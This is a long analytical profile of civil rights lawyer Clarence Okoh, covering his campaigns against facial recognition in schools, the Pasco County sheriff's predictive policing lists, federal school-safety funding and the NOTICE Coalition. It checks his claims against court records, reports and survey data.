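# Clarence Okoh: a civil rights lawyer's work on technology, policing and youth

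## Education and first years as a civil rights lawyer

Clarence Okoh is an American civil rights lawyer who works on the use of algorithms and surveillance technology against Black communities, and especially against young people in schools. He comes from Alabama, studied law at New York University (NYU), and has worked mostly for non-profit legal and policy organizations. He co-founded the NOTICE Coalition (No Tech Criminalization in Education), a national network of advocates who oppose the surveillance and criminalization of students.

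The main sources for Okoh's early jobs are CLASP's staff biography, *Clarence Okoh*, and a staff page at Georgetown Law. Contributor pages at Tech Policy Press (*Clarence Okoh*) and Just Tech (*Clarence Okoh*) cover more recent work. Few of the jobs have published dates.

- AmeriCorps member, Alabama
- Legal aide, Civil Rights Bureau, New York State Attorney General's Office
- Equal Justice Works Fellow, NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF): in post in July 2021
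- Just Tech Fellow, Social Science Research Council: 2022–2024
- Senior Policy Counsel, Center for Law and Social Policy (CLASP): from September 2022, if The Org, an online staff directory, has it right
- Senior Associate, Georgetown Law Center on Privacy and Technology: around January 2025, when Georgetown Law uploaded his staff portrait
- Senior Attorney for Civil Rights & Technology, TechTonic Justice: current post

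### Terms that recur in his work

Predictive policing means using data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it, and directing police accordingly. Forecasts about people produce a list of names, which can include people who have committed no crime.

The school-to-prison pipeline is the path by which school discipline and policing bring students into the criminal legal system. EdSurge's *Does Facial Recognition Belong in Schools?* (2024) gives a small example, in which a vape detector goes off in a school bathroom, a school police officer cites the student, and the case goes to a specialized teen vaping court.

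A practice has a disparate impact when it disproportionately harms a legally protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm. A camera system that misidentifies Black students more often than white students has a disparate impact even if its designers never thought about race.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) is the US federal law that limits disclosure of student records. Hurkadli and Stewart argue in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* that student privacy policy has not kept up with classroom surveillance.

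### Alabama, Chicago and New York

Okoh started out in direct service, helping people in person. According to Georgetown Law, his first position was with AmeriCorps, the federal program that places people in community service for a modest living allowance. CLASP says his early work involved leading initiatives for low-income families and Black communities in Alabama. The two biographies probably describe the same period, though neither names the organization where he served.

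Okoh earned a bachelor's degree in political science, with a minor in human rights, from the University of Chicago. He then went to NYU School of Law as a Root-Tilden-Kern Scholar. According to NYU Law's *Root-Tilden-Kern Public Interest Scholarships*, the program dates from 1951 and pays full tuition for three years, regardless of financial need, for students who promise to go into public service. NYU selects scholars for their commitment to public service, academic excellence and potential for leadership.

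Scholars must work in public service for five years, or three under some of the specialized awards, which require a narrower commitment. NYU Law presents this arrangement as freeing, since a graduate without tuition debt can afford to live on a public interest salary. Scholars also complete at least one ten-week summer internship, on a stipend, with a public interest organization or government agency, and first-year scholars get two older students as mentors, according to NYU Law's *About the Program*. These are the program's published terms, and the details may have differed when Okoh enrolled.

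At NYU he joined the Criminal Defense and Re-Entry Clinic ("re-entry" is the return to ordinary life after prison) and the Civil Rights Clinic. In both, law students handle real legal work under supervision. He was Colloquia Editor of the *NYU Review of Law & Social Change*, a student-run journal, and received the Dean John Sexton Prize.

He also worked as a legal aide in the New York State Attorney General's civil rights bureau. CLASP mentions the job alongside his law school activities, so he may have held it as a student. None of these biographies gives the year he graduated.

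### The fellowship at the Legal Defense Fund

Okoh joined the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF) as an Equal Justice Works Fellow. Thurgood Marshall founded LDF, a civil rights law organization, in 1940, and it has been separate from the NAACP since 1957.

Equal Justice Works is a non-profit that places new lawyers in public interest jobs. In its design-your-own fellowships, a graduating law student and a host organization propose a project on a particular legal problem, and the fellow spends two years at the host carrying it out. In a typical case, the National Consumer Law Center (2023) hired Nketiah Berko, a Yale law graduate and one of 76 fellows in that year's class, to help Black families keep their homes. Berko's plan, published by Equal Justice Works, was to represent heirs who needed loan modifications or faced liens, write guides for families, and produce a report with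 policy recommendations. LDF has hosted fellows working on quite different subjects. Latham & Watkins' *Equal Justice Works Fellows 2023* includes an LDF fellow who challenged discriminatory voting laws in the Deep South.

Okoh's project, in CLASP's words, set out to challenge "algorithmic racism and data-driven criminalization of Black communities". The standard example is a crime forecast built on arrest records, which show where police made arrests rather than where people broke the law. If a department has patrolled Black neighborhoods more heavily, the software will rate those neighborhoods as riskier, even if race is not one of its inputs, and send officers back to them. The officers then make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast.

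CLASP calls Okoh a civil rights litigator in this period and describes the project as interdisciplinary, while Georgetown Law says that he challenged police surveillance practices and algorithmic discrimination. Neither names a lawsuit, so it is hard to tell how much of the project took place in court.

### The 2021 case against facial recognition in schools

The best record of his thinking at LDF is an opinion article he wrote with John S. Cusick, then a Litigation Fellow there. In *Why Schools Need to Abandon Facial Recognition, not Double Down on it*, Okoh and Cusick (2021) called on school districts to get rid of facial recognition entirely. Fast Company published the article on 23 July 2021, as schools prepared to bring students back after the COVID-19 closures. Many districts were then considering spending federal pandemic relief money on facial recognition equipment, and some were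 considering using it to enforce ordinary discipline.

Okoh and Cusick argued that facial recognition is inaccurate and reproduces biases of age, race and ethnicity. They wrote that it is less accurate for children than for adults, partly because faces change during adolescence. Vendors nonetheless marketed it as a cheap public safety measure without disclosing the errors. The article also warned that constant surveillance can increase students' anxiety and stress, particularly when schools use the data for assessment or discipline. IAPP's *NAACP fellows*, a news digest for privacy professionals, quoted this warning.

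Even a low error rate matters when schools use facial recognition, because few of the people scanned are on the watchlist. The software turns a camera image of a face into a string of numbers, compares it with those of people on the watchlist, and sends an alert if the similarity passes a set threshold. If a hypothetical school scanned 1,000 people a day and the software wrongly matched one in every thousand, the school would get about one false alert a day, or 180 in a school year, while someone who really is on the list may turn up once or never. Almost every alert would be a mistake, and if the software erred more often on Black students, they would be stopped disproportionately often.

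The accuracy claim has good support. New York State later studied the question, and its reasons for acting included a higher rate of false matches for people of color, women and children, Newsday reported. Galligan, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) also found that accuracy varies by race in *Cameras in the Classroom*, a University of Michigan report.

There is less evidence on how the cameras affect students. According to the University of Michigan's *Facial Recognition in Schools*, Galligan and colleagues inferred the technology's likely effects largely from case studies of similar older technologies, and chose schools partly because facial recognition was not yet widespread there. They strongly recommended a ban. Their method is a sensible way to study a technology before it spreads, but it does not measure anxiety among students at schools that have the cameras. The ACLU of Massachusetts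 also predicts student anxiety, and adds that more than 50 educational institutions in 24 states had tested or adopted software from Clearview AI, a company whose database holds billions of photographs taken from social media.

Okoh and Cusick objected both to the software's error rates and to its use in disciplining students. The second objection will probably last longer, because improving the software would reduce its errors but also make it more efficient at catching students for minor offenses.

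Schools buy these systems because they fear shootings. EdSurge illustrates the safety case with the 2018 attack at Santa Fe High School in Texas, in which ten people died. The school district in Lockport, in western New York, switched on a facial recognition system in January 2020. Its superintendent told Education Week (2020) that students, staff and visitors should not lose this "additional layer of security". This is a modest claim that the system, on top of locks and guards, might stop a known threat at the door.

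The argument is reasonable for keeping out a banned adult but much weaker for stopping a student. Time reported that state officials let Lockport activate the system on the condition that it enter no students into its database of potential threats. The accused attacker at Santa Fe was a student at the school, so a system under Lockport's rules would have had no entry for him. Dropping the condition would close that gap, but the school would then be keeping a watchlist of its own students, which is close to what Okoh and Cusick feared.

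In 2024, EdSurge asked Okoh why schools rely so heavily on surveillance. He said that police are the best-funded public service in most communities, so where mental health care, after-school programs and arts programs are missing, people turn to law enforcement "because they're the only thing that's available." This explains the demand for cameras fairly well, but it leaves open whether the alternatives would stop a shooting. Supporters of facial recognition leave the same question open about their cameras.

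### Where the law stands

Parents challenged Lockport's $1.4 million system in court, the district stopped using it later in 2020, and the state imposed a moratorium that December. The law barred schools from buying or using biometric identifying technology (tools that recognize people by their faces, fingerprints or other physical traits) until July 2022 or until the state education commissioner authorized it, whichever came later. The commissioner could not authorize it until the state's Office of Information Technology Services had issued a report. The legislature wanted the report to cover, among other things, whether false identifications differ by race, gender and age, how long schools may keep the data, and whether police may see it.

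The report cited the Michigan study and concluded that the risks to privacy and civil rights outweighed the possible security benefits. On 27 September 2023, Commissioner Betty Rosa issued the order that bars schools across the state from buying or using facial recognition (New York State Education Department, 2023). Local districts can decide whether to use fingerprint readers and other biometric tools, but they must consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. In a later opinion article for The Hill, Okoh pointed to New York's ban as an example to follow. No source connects his 2021 article with the order.

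The ban still stood in November 2026, when Privacy International's *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools* listed it. However, the statute lets the commissioner authorize the technology, and a future commissioner could presumably do so. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), a bill introduced in March, would remove that power and write a wider biometric ban into the statute, with exceptions such as fingerprint logins and employees who consent. The Senate had passed a similar bill in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics in schools ignite debate about privacy versus security*. Ban the Scan, a coalition campaigning for the 2026 bill, lists it as active, so it is not yet law.

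Colorado prohibits schools from contracting for facial recognition but allows exceptions, which the legislature revised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Limited Use of Facial Recognition Services by Schools* (2025). One Texas district has the technology at 32 entryways, according to Privacy International. Congress has not banned the technology in schools. Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026) reports that the moratorium bill revived in September 2026 would require explicit congressional authorization for federal biometric systems. A school district's cameras are not a federal system.

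### The turn to algorithmic policing

Okoh's biographies list his service work in Alabama, the criminal defense clinic and his work on police software in order, without connecting them or explaining why he changed subject. Equal Justice Works applicants commonly design their own fellowship projects. If Okoh did, he had settled on algorithms before he arrived at LDF, but there is no record of what led him to them.

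According to his Tech Policy Press biography, Okoh's work on technology, policing and youth began with a civil rights campaign he led with community partners in Pasco County, Florida, against a predictive policing program that extended into schools.

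## The campaign against predictive policing in Pasco County

Pasco County lies north of Tampa on Florida's Gulf coast. Chris Nocco became sheriff there in 2011 and built his department around what it called intelligence-led policing, which meant using records to identify likely offenders and focusing deputies on them. Its main opponent was the PASCO Coalition (People Against the Surveillance of Children and Overpolicing), of which Okoh was an original member. In a letter to the Justice Department, the PASCO Coalition (2023) distinguished three programs, and several of the disputes below depend on which one is at issue.

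- The at-risk youth list covered middle and high school students and drew on school and child-welfare records.
- The prolific offender list covered people of any age with repeated arrests.
- The focused deterrence lists covered adults with violent or drug-related arrests. A federal grant awarded in 2018 paid for them.

### How a student got on the list

The Tampa Bay Times revealed the at-risk youth list in November 2020, working largely from the Sheriff's Office's 82-page intelligence manual. An analyst started with school rosters and matched each student to the district's Early Warning System, which tracks grades, attendance and behavior. The office added case histories from a state child-welfare database, which Florida lets police use to investigate abuse and find missing children. It also used its own files on runaways, curfew violations, custody disputes, drugs and alcohol, and who was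 friends with whom.

The office then scored each student in 16 categories and labeled them on track, at risk, off track or critical in each. A single D on a report card or three absences in a quarter was enough for "at risk", as was having suffered abuse, seen violence at home or had a parent go to prison. A child could do badly in several categories without having broken any rule. In a letter to the school district, the PASCO Coalition (2021) said grade averages were coded green above 2.49, yellow from 2.0 to 2.49 and red below 2.0.

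The Sheriff's Office said that 420 children were on the list, a figure the coalition later repeated as the number of children targeted. Far more students had their records searched, though estimates vary widely. In testimony to an advisory committee of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, Okoh said the district had shared the records of nearly 18,000 students (*Written Statement of Clarence Okoh*, 2024). That figure appears only in his testimony, where he doesn't explain how he arrived at it. The Times reported that the schools covered had more than 30,000 students, and the coalition said in its 2021 letter that the office may have had access to the records of over 50,000 students a year.

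School resource officers, the deputies stationed in schools, worked from the list. The manual directed them to visit the homes of the most at-risk students, collect information about priority offenders' activities and friends, and look for "the seeds of criminal activity". One officer's annual review praised him for filing nearly two dozen field interview reports on at-risk students. The office did not tell the children or their parents about the list. The Times could not establish how being on it changed the way deputies treated a particular student.

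### What deputies did to families

The evidence about the prolific offender list is much better. *An Assessment of the Pasco County Sheriff's Office's Focused Deterrence Strategy* (Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn, 2022) quotes the office's definition, under which a person qualified after at least two arrests for burglary, theft or violent crime. Analysts then ranked people by the number and severity of their offenses, gang affiliation and the time since their last arrest. According to the Times, about one in ten of those targeted were teenagers.

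Deputies made repeated "prolific offender checks" at these people's homes. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account by the law firm that later sued the sheriff, describes deputies looking for long grass, missing house numbers, unvaccinated pets and tinted car windows so they could write citations. In one body-camera video, a deputy told a woman they were citing her because her son was on the list. One deputy wrote in an email that the office wanted these people to "move away or go to prison". A colleague boasted in a performance review of helping to get people evicted from thirteen addresses.

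In his testimony, Okoh treated the two lists as one. He described a student database that deputies used to push children and their families out of the community, but the emails and videos about driving families out concern the prolific offender list. The coalition cites press reports that many children were on both lists, but a student placed on the at-risk list because of a D did not necessarily get midnight visits from deputies.

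### The sheriff's reply

The Sheriff's Office rejected the term "predictive policing". In Florida Politics' *Pasco Sheriff's Office pushes back against allegations of harassment, targeting*, the office distinguished guessing who will commit crimes from intelligence-led policing, which it called an established method used around the world. It said the system was based "SOLELY on an individual's criminal history", ignored age and gender, and followed from research showing that 6% of people commit 60% of crime. It also said the former deputies who had spoken to the Times had all resigned or lost their jobs for cause.

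That defense dates from September 2020 and responded to the paper's first articles, which were about prolific offenders. It describes that list only loosely, because the office counted suspicions as well as arrests and adjusted scores for a person's "potential" to reoffend. Estimating that potential is forecasting, even when it is done with a spreadsheet. The defense does not describe the at-risk youth list at all, because grades and childhood abuse are not criminal history.

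A spokesperson for the sheriff's office said the school list identified children at risk of truancy, mental health problems, victimization, self-harm or substance abuse as well as crime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida sheriff keeps 'secret list' of potentially criminal students*. The office told the Times that it used the list for mentoring, and gave fishing trips and free clothes as examples. But the manual did not mention the risks other than crime, and in five places it described efforts to find children likely to become criminals. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cited, called the link between childhood trauma and crime "extremely weak" and said that most of the children flagged would never get into serious trouble.

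The schools superintendent, Kurt Browning, made a better case for sharing some information. He pointed to the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and said two-way sharing could save lives. Federal privacy law lets schools give police information about a specific threat, but LeRoy Rooker, who oversaw student privacy at the U.S. Department of Education for more than two decades, told the Times that a district can't hand over every student's record.

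### From a records request to a coalition

After the Times investigation, the Legal Defense Fund filed a public records request with the school district about its data-sharing agreement with the sheriff. In the announcement, Okoh's colleague John Cusick focused on racial disparities in school discipline. Okoh, then a fellow at the fund, argued more broadly that "there is no place for predictive policing technology in school settings", and named immigrant students and students with disabilities among those at risk.

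The PASCO Coalition formed in 2020 and announced itself on 26 April 2021. It lists more than 90 individual members and over 30 organizations. These include local groups such as the Pasco County NAACP, Pasco Pride and the area's League of Women Voters, and state groups such as Disability Rights Florida. Among the national members are the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), Color of Change, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, LDF and CLASP.

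In a letter dated 4 May 2021, the coalition made seven demands of the district, including that it end the data-sharing, erase the lists, tell every affected family in writing and ban predictive policing. The coalition based its privacy argument on FERPA, the federal student records law. Under that law, a school resource officer may see a record for a legitimate educational purpose, but may not pass it to the rest of the Sheriff's Office without parental consent or a specific legal exception. The coalition argued that looking for future offenders was not an educational purpose.

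The letter also raised Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits race discrimination in federally funded programs. Black children made up 7% of Pasco's students but 14% of those the schools referred to police and 23% of those they expelled. A score that counts discipline referrals would carry this disparity into the list. The coalition inferred that the list was racially skewed but did not have the demographic data to show it.

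On the same day, the school board voted unanimously to change its information-sharing agreement with the sheriff's office. According to Pasco County Schools' *Pasco Schools and Sheriff's Office Update Agreement Regarding Information Sharing* (2021), school resource officers lost access to grades, attendance, discipline records and the Early Warning System. The Associated Press (2021) reported that the change came during a U.S. Department of Education investigation into whether the data sharing violated federal law. A sheriff's analyst on the schools' threat-assessment team kept access, and the sheriff's office could still get data in emergencies.

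Okoh credits the coalition's advocacy with ending bulk data-sharing. It probably helped, but the newspaper and the federal investigators were also pressing the district, and the board can hardly have been responding to a letter dated the day of the vote. The coalition itself did not think at the time that the sharing had stopped. It objected in the Tampa Bay Times, in *'Predictive policing' continues in Pasco's school; it's been amended, not ended*, that the revisions lasted only until 30 June. In 2023 it still complained that a newer agreement, for 2022 to 2025, left the sheriff's intelligence staff with access to student records.

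### The federal review and the 200% figure

In July 2021, the Times published a letter that the Sheriff's Office had been sending to people on the focused deterrence lists. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, the part of the Justice Department that had made the grant, ordered work to stop in August and commissioned an outside review. The coalition says that in the fall it asked the bureau to examine all three programs. The bureau limited the review to the program its grant had funded.

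Travis Taniguchi and Katherine Hoogesteyn, of the National Policing Institute, therefore studied a program that excluded anyone under 18 and used no school records. People needed at least 15 points to qualify, and the program gave points for factors including a recent gun arrest (five), gang affiliation (five), being the victim of a shooting (one) and each recent contact with police (one). The researchers interviewed staff and residents, reviewed documents, and compiled the monthly lists from October 2020 to August 2021. They then compared how often deputies arrested or stopped the 101 listed people while they were on the lists and while they were not.

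Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn found no sign that being listed brought more police attention. People averaged 0.076 recorded contacts a month while on a list and 0.154 while off it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance in the regression analysis. Race made no detectable difference to the likelihood of contact. The researchers thought the program might be deterring crime, but called the result preliminary. However, people qualified because deputies had recently arrested them, so their arrests were likely to fall afterwards anyway. The counts also did not allow for time in jail, which could have lowered the rate for listed periods.

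The review was more critical of the program's lack of openness. The researchers found little evidence that the office had tried to explain the program to the public. They managed to speak to only seven community members, four suggested by the Sheriff's Office and three reached through the coalition.

In its letter of 12 September 2023, the coalition wrote that Black residents were overrepresented on the lists "by rates as high as 200%". The figure comes from the violent offender list, on which 12 of 73 people, or 16.4%, were Black, compared with 8.5% of the county's residents. That is 1.9 times their share of the population, or 93% above it. "Overrepresented by 200%" would ordinarily mean three times their share, or about 19 Black people on the list. The coalition's figure is roughly right only if it means that Black residents' share of the list was 200% of their share of the population.

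The benchmark may also be too high, which would support the coalition's case. The 8.5% counts only Black residents and non-Hispanic white residents, while the lists included Hispanic people. Black people make up 6.7% of the whole county, and their share of the violent offender list was about two and a half times that. On the drug offender list, three of 28 people were Black, which is 1.3 times their share on the review's benchmark. Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn warned that with so few people, a handful of names would change the results. They called Black people "somewhat over-represented", which is a fairer summary than the coalition's.

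The coalition had a stronger objection to the scoring itself, because many points came from arrests or police contacts rather than convictions, so any bias in whom deputies stopped would raise people's scores. The review reported no test of the scoring for bias or accuracy. The coalition asked the Justice Department to halt other grants to the sheriff, open a Title VI investigation, delete the data and stop funding discriminatory policing technology.

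Okoh testified that the coalition had prompted federal officials to terminate the grant. His testimony is the only account of the termination, and he gave no date or official reason for it. The coalition may well have influenced the decision, but the bureau had frozen the money before the coalition contacted it.

### The Justice Department's agreement with the schools

On 5 March 2024 the Justice Department announced a settlement with the school district. Later that month, Okoh told the advisory committee that the department had found that the district violated the Americans with Disabilities Act by sharing data with police. The department's documents do not support this claim.

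The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) concluded that the district had discriminated against students with disabilities through suspensions, threat assessments and referrals to law enforcement. One principal suspended a kindergartener with an emotional disability four times in about two months. Schools called officers over behavior that was not dangerous, and some threat assessments ended with officers taking students for involuntary psychiatric examination. The investigators read more than 10,000 emails between the district and the Sheriff's Office, but the department's findings letter makes no finding about the at-risk youth list or the sharing of student records.

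The PASCO Coalition welcomed the result in *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement*, issued the day after the announcement, but correctly acknowledged that the agreement "does not directly address" the sheriff's predictive policing program. Threat assessments do involve schools passing information to police, which may be what Okoh had in mind. The settlement regulates that contact without banning it. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the district must set rules for when staff may call police and must give officers "narrowly tailored" information about a student's disability when relevant. The district disputed the department's conclusions and admitted no violation.

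Okoh also said that the coalition had pushed the department to investigate. The department began reviewing allegations in December 2020, a month after the Times revealed the school list, but the coalition says it began appealing to the department in 2021. Going by these dates, the coalition itself did not prompt the inquiry, though a member organization may have complained earlier.

### Two lawsuits

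The coalition lacked demographic data, so one of its members, the Florida chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR-Florida), asked the sheriff for public records with anonymized information about the people on the lists. The sheriff refused. CAIR-Florida sued in September 2022, according to FlaglerLive's *Pasco Sheriff Ordered to Pay Legal Fees After Suppressing Public Records* (2025), with lawyers from LDF, the SPLC and Southern Legal Counsel, a Florida public interest law firm.

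The sheriff handed over the records during the litigation, after nearly two years of delay, but refused to pay the group's legal costs. The trial court sided with him. Southern Legal Counsel's *Civil Rights Organizations File Appeal* (2024) announced the appeal that June. On 21 May 2025, Florida's Second District Court of Appeal reversed the decision in *Cair Florida, Inc. v. Nocco, Sheriff of Pasco County* (2025). It held that the sheriff's office should have released the records with any confidential parts blacked out, and that the office owed the fees.

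Okoh testified in March 2024 that "we successfully challenged the Sheriff in court to gain access to open records", 14 months before the appeals court ruled. His statement is fair if it refers to getting the documents, which the sheriff handed over under pressure from the lawsuit.

The sheriff's biggest legal defeat came from outside the coalition. The Institute for Justice (2021), a non-profit law firm not on the coalition's membership list, filed a federal lawsuit on 11 March 2021, before the coalition had announced itself. Its four clients were one person on the prolific offender list and three parents of listed children. The sheriff settled on 4 December 2024, just before trial.

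In the settlement, the sheriff admitted that the checks had violated the plaintiffs' constitutional rights. Deputies had gone beyond what the Fourth Amendment allows police who knock on a door, interfered with family relationships that the First Amendment protects, and infringed the liberty that the Fourteenth protects. The sheriff agreed never to revive the program, and the federal court can enforce that promise. His office also paid $105,000, according to FOX 13 News' *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, but said it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe". It noted that a court had found its written policies constitutional. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) reported that the office had already told the court in 2023 that it was phasing out the list.

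The settlement concerned home visits under the prolific offender program. The coalition's first complaint was that the district had broken federal privacy law by sharing student records. The settlement, the records ruling and the Justice Department agreement all left that question undecided.

### Okoh's part in the campaign

According to his Tech Policy Press biography, Okoh led the campaign with community partners. In his testimony he called himself an original member of a coalition of over 30 organizations, which fits the record better. He spoke for LDF when it made its records request, and both LDF and his next employer, CLASP, belonged to the coalition. But the coalition signed its letters collectively, and the appeals court's opinion names Daniel Marshall of Southern Legal Counsel and Amia Trigg of LDF, not Okoh, as lawyers for CAIR-Florida.

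He may have done more than the signatures show. The 2023 letter cites an article by Okoh on algorithmic discrimination and a CLASP brief he co-wrote, which suggests he helped draft the letter. He could also have led LDF's share of the work, or the campaign's early stages, without appearing much in public documents. By the time of the letter he was at CLASP, where he used the Pasco case to explain the legal barriers facing families who challenge such programs.

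## Policy work at CLASP and the case for a ban in schools

The Center for Law and Social Policy (CLASP) is a non-profit in Washington, D.C., that campaigns for policies to reduce poverty. Okoh joined its youth team as Senior Policy Counsel, and his published work there consists of briefs, testimony and open letters rather than lawsuits. According to CLASP, he led work across several teams to help low-income communities of color resist new threats from the criminal legal system. He took an abolitionist approach, seeking to replace policing and prisons with care and public services rather than reform them. This helps explain why he calls for bans on technology that other critics want to regulate with safeguards.

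The post overlapped with a fellowship from the Social Science Research Council, a non-profit that supports social research. In June 2022 the council chose Okoh as one of its first six Just Tech Fellows, from 600 applications. Each fellow received more than $250,000 over two years to spend as they saw fit, according to the Ford Foundation's *The Just Tech Fellowship Names Its Inaugural Class* (2022). Okoh proposed to study how "carceral technologies", the tools of policing and imprisonment, affect the rights of Black students in school systems with long histories of racial discrimination. He also planned to examine whether these tools push students out of school and how they relate to youth poverty. In *Black Codes*, a set of slides about the project, Okoh described his methods as legal and qualitative. He relied on other people's surveys for numbers.

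### The New Jim Code and data criminalization

Okoh took his main framework from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who used the phrase "New Jim Code" in *Race After Technology* (2019) for new technology that reproduces existing inequality while its promoters present it as fairer or more objective than what came before. The name plays on Jim Crow, the segregation laws of the American South. A sheriff who openly picked out students by race would invite a lawsuit, but one who used a score based on school discipline records could pick out many of the same students with a method that looks neutral.

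Data criminalization is the use of records about young people to mark, watch or punish them as suspects. Pfefferkorn and Okoh (2023), in *Digital Pushout*, credited the term to Puck Lo of the Community Justice Exchange. Okoh (2024), in *Dangerous Data*, distinguished it from school surveillance, which is the monitoring of students by cameras, sensors or software on their laptops. Data criminalization also happens outside schools. One of his examples is New York City's gang database. In 2019, more than 98% of the people in it were non-white, and over 1,400 were under 18.

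Okoh objects to police getting hold of records about students, whether or not AI is involved. Okoh told the civil rights commission's advisory committee that school police in Boston passed an estimated 135 incident reports about students to an intelligence center that federal agencies also used, and that at least one student was deported. Those reports were ordinary written records. Software makes it easier for police to get such records on a large scale.

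### The 2023 brief on federal money

Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act in June 2022 after a series of mass shootings. Most commentators treated it as a gun control and mental health law. In *The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act*, Anyangwe and Okoh (2023) welcomed the mental health money but attacked the $1.5 billion the law gave the Justice Department. They worried most about a grant program called STOP School Violence. It encourages districts to form threat assessment teams, in which school staff, police and mental health workers share information about students who might be dangerous.

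The brief is unreliable on the size of this program. Anyangwe and Okoh gave its new funding as $300 million in one place and $200 million in another, and they called the Justice Department's $1.5 billion "annual". They also wrote that the law raised the program's funding by 40%. According to the chart in *Dangerous Data*, the program's budget had never passed $135 million a year, so a 40% rise would be at most $54 million a year, and the $300 million must cover several years. They did not estimate how much of it would be spent on surveillance technology rather than training or staff.

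Anyangwe and Okoh cited stronger evidence on school policing, though it concerns officers rather than software. A study they cited, by Emily Weisburst, found that federal grants for police in schools raised middle school discipline rates by 6%, and that exposure to a three-year grant was associated with a 2.5% fall in high school graduation. They wanted Congress to end the Justice Department funding. Failing that, they wanted agencies to forbid its use for monitoring young people's social media, predictive policing, facial recognition and data-sharing agreements with police.

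The White House defended the law in *A Report on the Implementation of the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act* (2024) and credited it with helping to bring violent crime close to a 50-year low. Crime falls for many reasons, and this claim covers the whole law, so it is almost no evidence of whether the school grants worked.

### The NOTICE Coalition and its letter

Okoh founded the NOTICE Coalition with Marika Pfefferkorn of the Twin Cities Innovation Alliance, the Minnesota group that became the coalition's parent organization. Both had experience of local fights, Okoh's in Pasco County and Pfefferkorn's in the St. Paul area. Pfefferkorn told GovTech for *Group Seeks Federal Funding Ban on AI-Powered Surveillance* that parents and residents there had stopped police, local governments and schools from setting up an information-sharing network. By November 2023, Okoh and Pfefferkorn were recruiting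 members and collecting signatures for a letter to the U.S. Department of Education.

The coalition sent it on 18 March 2024, with 41 other organizations signing. The NOTICE Coalition's *The Department of Education Must Prohibit Public Schools from Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains six requests:

- Ban schools from using federal grants for police surveillance technology.
- Stop spending the department's own discretionary money on it.
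- Help districts audit algorithms for scientific validity and legal compliance.
- Measure how common the technology is.
- Investigate districts that use algorithms to discriminate, and cut off their funding where necessary.
- Give young people, caregivers and people with disabilities a leading role in setting policy.

The letter did not call for keeping all AI out of schools. According to its full title, it opposed using AI and police surveillance technology to abuse the rights of marginalized young people. A ban on federal grants would also leave districts free to buy cameras with local money, but Okoh thought federal money was driving the purchases. He told Langreo (2024), in *Civil Rights Groups Seek Federal Funding Ban on AI-Powered Surveillance Tools*, that schools had spent a lot of COVID-era funds on such technology and that vendors advertise the grants to schools.

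Pfefferkorn expected an answer within weeks. Okoh repeated the request in *Dangerous Data* that May. He and a coalition colleague reviewed the movement's progress in *No Data About Us Without Us* (Barabas and Okoh, 2025) and reported no federal ban.

### The argument in the 2024 testimony

A week after the letter, Okoh made his fullest case for a ban in written testimony to the Pennsylvania Advisory Committee of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights.

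Okoh starts from the premise that schools are buying police technology without examining it. He lists facial recognition, weapons detectors, vape sensors, license plate readers, drones and predictive policing, and uses Pasco County as his main example.

He then argued that bias can enter an algorithm at any stage, starting with the choice of problem, before anyone writes code. For example, a district that wants to predict which children will commit crimes will build a different tool from one that wants to know which children need a counselor. Developers can also introduce bias by training the software on records of past discrimination, and schools or police can introduce it when they decide where to use the tool and on whom. His argument explains well why testing software for accuracy isn't enough, since an accurate tool can still be built for a bad purpose.

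Okoh went further in criticizing software meant to detect aggression or emotion from a child's face or voice. He linked it to phrenology and other racist pseudoscience, and suggested that using it may amount to intentional discrimination. The discrimination argument seems overstated, because a method's history is weak evidence of what a school district intended. His simpler objection, that the software lacks scientific validation, is stronger.

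Many statutes apply, from Title VI to FERPA, but Okoh argued that three obstacles keep existing law from dealing with the harm. First, some models are so opaque that even their developers can't explain a score, which makes it hard to prove what caused an unequal result. Second, schools often adopt the tools without telling anyone, so families don't know there is something to challenge. Third, courts have remedies designed for individual acts of discrimination, while one system can affect thousands of students.

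Pasco shows the secrecy problem well, since the sheriff had access to student records for almost a decade before the public found out. But it is a poor example of an opaque model, because anyone who read the sheriff's manual could follow the scoring.

Okoh also left out *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), which may be the largest obstacle. In that case, the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs cannot sue under Title VI over disparate impact alone. A family must prove intentional race discrimination or persuade a federal agency to act, so the coalition's request for federal enforcement is more important than its place in a list of six suggests.

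Okoh suggested data purges and "algorithmic disgorgement" as remedies. In a purge, a court orders an agency to delete records it should not have. Disgorgement also requires deleting the model trained on those records. Without it, a vendor could erase a district's discipline records but keep a risk score trained on them, which would go on ranking new students the same way. Neither remedy undoes an arrest or an eviction. Okoh also wanted policymakers to consider reparations and "transformative justice", which tries to repair harm and change its causes rather than punish.

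He concluded that lawmakers at every level should ban police surveillance technology from schools and stop paying for it.

### What the teacher survey can show

Okoh's figures for how common the technology is come mostly from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit that works on civil liberties online. CDT also belongs to his coalition, according to the NOTICE Coalition's *No Tech Criminalization in Education (NOTICE)*. For CDT's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2023), researchers asked 1,005 teachers of grades 6 to 12, in an online survey, which of a list of practices their school or district used. CDT's *Out of Step* (2025) reports results from a survey of 1,006 teachers in the summer of 2024.

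| Practice reported by teachers | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing student data with police | 38% | 35% |
| Facial recognition cameras | 33% | 31% |
| Predicting crime or violence | 36% | 20% |
| Tracking students' location | 36% | 26% |

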